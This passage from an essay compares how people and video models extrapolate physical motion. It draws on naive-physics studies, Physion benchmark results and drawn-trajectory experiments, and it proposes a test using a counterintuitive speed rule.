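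EXAM also weakens the contrast between imitating examples and following rules. It stores examples and contains no general formula, yet it extrapolates well beyond them by using the difference between two neighbouring examples. By this account, many people differ from the ball models more because they continue a local trend than because they have grasped a law. In *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005) later developed rule-based models with their own learning mechanisms and tested them against associative ones.

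The dissertation *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* found that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training relation very well. For a rule of motion, that knowledge comes from a lifetime of watching things move.

### The ball that leaves a curved tube

Some of what adults believe about motion is wrong. In a study by Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* (1980), 47 students looked at diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and drew what would happen once nothing forced the balls to curve. The correct answer is always a straight line, but 33% of the students drew a path that kept curving for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% did so for a spiral tube, and 30% did so for a ball whirled on a string.

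Some of the students said in interviews that the tube or string gives the ball a curving momentum, which gradually wears off. McCloskey and colleagues compared this to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving body carries a force that keeps it going until the force runs out. A model that predicts a planet's motion by continuing its ellipse would make a similar mistake if the star suddenly vanished.

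Of the 47 students, 24 (51%) drew a curve after the spiral. Only 15 students had never taken a physics course, so at least nine of those who made this error had taken one. They had presumably been taught the law of inertia, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who has learned a law extrapolates it easily. However, they may have passed the course without learning the law.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether the drawings show a settled theory of motion. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985), adults chose the correct path for a ball leaving a curved tube more often when the options were shown in motion than as still pictures. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people were more accurate when catching a real ball as it came out of the tube. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*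 argues that people's physical intuitions vary with the task rather than the physical principle involved.

In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. The youngest children did as well as the students, but school-aged children did worse, so the error doesn't steadily decline with age.

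The impetus theory fails to explain some other errors. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) studied the belief that a thrown ball keeps accelerating after it leaves the hand. If people thought the throw gave the ball an impetus that immediately began to wear off, they would expect the ball to slow down. Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people instead project the thrower's intentions onto the ball.

Of these tasks, catching is perhaps the closest to a video model's, which is to take in moving frames and produce the rest of the motion. A catcher sees a real event and has to act on a prediction. People choosing between animations also see motion, but they only have to recognise the right answer, while people drawing on paper have to produce an answer without seeing any motion. A 51% error rate on a paper diagram is therefore a poor estimate of how adults would do in the ball models' test, though it does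 show that their extrapolation isn't always easy or correct.

### Pucks in an unfamiliar world

Adults can also work out some of the physics of an unfamiliar world. In *Learning physical parameters from dynamic scenes*, Ullman, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) showed people five-second clips of pucks moving on a simulated table, a little like air hockey seen from above. The pucks collided with each other and with fixed obstacles, and slid over patches that might slow them down. Pucks of some colours might attract or repel each other, and a force might pull everything in one direction. People had to estimate several of these hidden properties.

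This is another case of underspecification. A puck that picks up speed slowly may be heavy, or it may be crossing a rough patch with high friction. Ullman and colleagues compared people with an ideal learner that weighs every possible combination of hidden properties by how well it explains the motion. In the world they describe, a puck has a mass of 1, 3 or 9, a patch has one of three levels of friction, and two pucks attract each other, repel each other or exert no force on each other.

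People's estimates were generally sensible and consistent but contained systematic errors. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people approximate the ideal calculation by starting from simple cues in the motion and then searching for hidden properties that fit.

This is impressive given only five seconds of evidence, but the ideal learner starts with most of the physics built in. It assumes that acceleration equals force divided by mass and only has to estimate the missing values. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether people are born with something like this assumption or learn it very early. Their participants were therefore more like ProgGen, which filled in the missing parts of a physics program, than like a diffusion model trained from random weights. Estimating a mass also differs from extrapolating. To test extrapolation, researchers could ask the same people to predict the motion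 of a puck heavier or faster than any they had seen.

### People and models on the same scenes

A direct comparison requires people and models to predict the same events. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a large test of this kind, built from simulated scenes of falling towers, dominoes, rolling objects, draped cloth and other events. A viewer sees the first 1.5 seconds and predicts whether two marked objects will touch. Exactly half of the 1,200 test clips end in contact, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

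Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people, who were right 71% of the time on average. No model that worked from images came close. Models that received the exact positions of all the objects' parts did much better, and one of them matched people's overall accuracy. The image models did no better when their predictions of the future were added to what they had extracted from the opening frames. Their success seems to have come from clues visible in those frames, not from working out what would happen next.

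These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the ones behind LDR and PISA, tested V-JEPA 2, the model from the coin experiment. The model scored 73.2%, while people scored 74.2% by the researchers' calculation. However, the model's most common answer differed from most people's on 26.4% of the scenes.

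There were only two possible answers, so whenever the model and people differed, one of them was right. Only the model was right on about 13% of the scenes, only people were right on about 14%, and both were wrong on about 13%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 39% of scenes, so the model and people find some of the same scenes hard, but far from all. People outperformed the model by about 12 percentage points on rolling and sliding and by 10.5 on dominoes, while the model outperformed people by about 12 on objects linked together.

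Li and colleagues contrast the 26.4% with a disagreement of only 4.8% among people. The 4.8% comes from comparing the majority votes of two groups of about fifty people each, which removes most individual differences. Two individuals would disagree much more often. But the comparison with the model also uses majority votes, so it shows that the model departs from people's shared answers. Li and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that models rely more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation between features of the scenes and the answers, which cannot show how people or models reach those answers.

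People and the model also had very unequal preparation. People had ten practice trials with feedback. V-JEPA 2 kept its pretrained weights, but the small network that turned its latents into answers was trained on about 8,000 labelled clips. The model received eight frames from the opening, while people watched it as continuous video. The training clips came from the same eight types of scene as the test clips, so Li and colleagues' comparison provides little evidence about extrapolation.

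#### Drawing what happens next

Physion collects only yes-or-no answers, but in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) asked people for an object's whole path. They filmed a ball, a cube and a spinning top being dropped, and stopped each recording at the moment of either release or impact. Fifteen people saw the final frame from 20 of these clips, with a short description of what had just happened, then wrote what would happen next and drew the object's path. Six video models continued the same kinds of clip.

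Only two of the models, Runway Gen-4.5 and Google's Veo 3.1, received a single frame, as the people did. The other four received about a third to half a second of video, which gave them more evidence than the people had, so their results can't be compared as directly with the people's.

After a release, 61% of people's written answers matched the first event in the real recording, and after an impact 47% did. These figures understate how well people did, because the scoring counts only the first event each person mentions. Someone who writes that a released ball will hit the table may expect the same motion as someone who writes that it will fall.

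Arriaga Santana and colleagues compared paths using the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two curves when we follow both from start to finish. For releases, the typical drawing was 0.75 object sizes from the real path, while Veo's paths were 0.40 away. But Veo's figure covers only 7 of the 11 release scenes, because Veo didn't move the object measurably in the other four. Runway moved the object measurably in 4 of the 11, too few for a reliable distance.

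In a larger set of clips, both models nearly always made the object fall eventually, but the fall typically started 0.94 seconds late for Veo and 1.73 seconds late for Runway. Part of the delay may arise because a single frame does not show that the hand is opening at that instant. People saw the same frame, but they answered with drawings, which cannot show a delay.

A drop is also easy to draw. An object released from rest falls straight down whether gravity is strong or weak, so a good drawing does not show that a person knows how fast things fall. Drawings of impacts are more informative, and they varied about twice as much. In one scene, the cube stayed where it landed. Only 27% of people had predicted this, while 40% had predicted the same first movement that two of the models generated. All these scenes were familiar, and nobody learned a new rule during the experiment.

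### A test with the same partial training

No published study appears to have given people and video models the same partial training and then tested both outside the range it covered. Showing adults the ball videos would not be enough, because an adult who watched balls moving at 2.5 to 4.0 and then correctly continued the motion of one moving at 1.5 might be relying entirely on earlier experience. The ball models were trained from scratch and had no such experience. A pretrained model is a somewhat fairer match, although it was trained on video and has never thrown or caught anything.

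A better test would use a rule that everyday experience contradicts. Suppose that a ball changes speed when it crosses a line on the screen, and that its new speed is 8 divided by its old one. Fast balls then leave slowly and slow balls leave fast. People and models would watch the same clips, with entry speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, and then see a ball enter at 1.5. Each way of extrapolating gives a different answer:

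| Way of extrapolating | Speed after the line |
|---|---|
| Intended rule | 5.33 |
| Straight line from the edge of the training range | 4.48 |
| Nearest training example | 3.20 |
| Average training outcome | 2.51 |
| Ordinary inertia | 1.50 |

People could press a key when they expect the hidden ball to reach a mark. Researchers could then calculate the speed each person expected and compare it with the ball's speed in a generated clip. People and models should see the same opening frames and the same few hundred training clips, because 30,000 clips are too many for a person to watch. Researchers should test both pretrained models and models trained from scratch, each with several random seeds, and show the results for each person and each seed separately.

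The function-learning results suggest that most adults would give an answer closer to 4.5 than to 5.3, and that a few would stay at 3.2. Some might fall back on inertia and answer 1.5. That is the worst of the five answers here, although it is correct for every ball in the original experiment.
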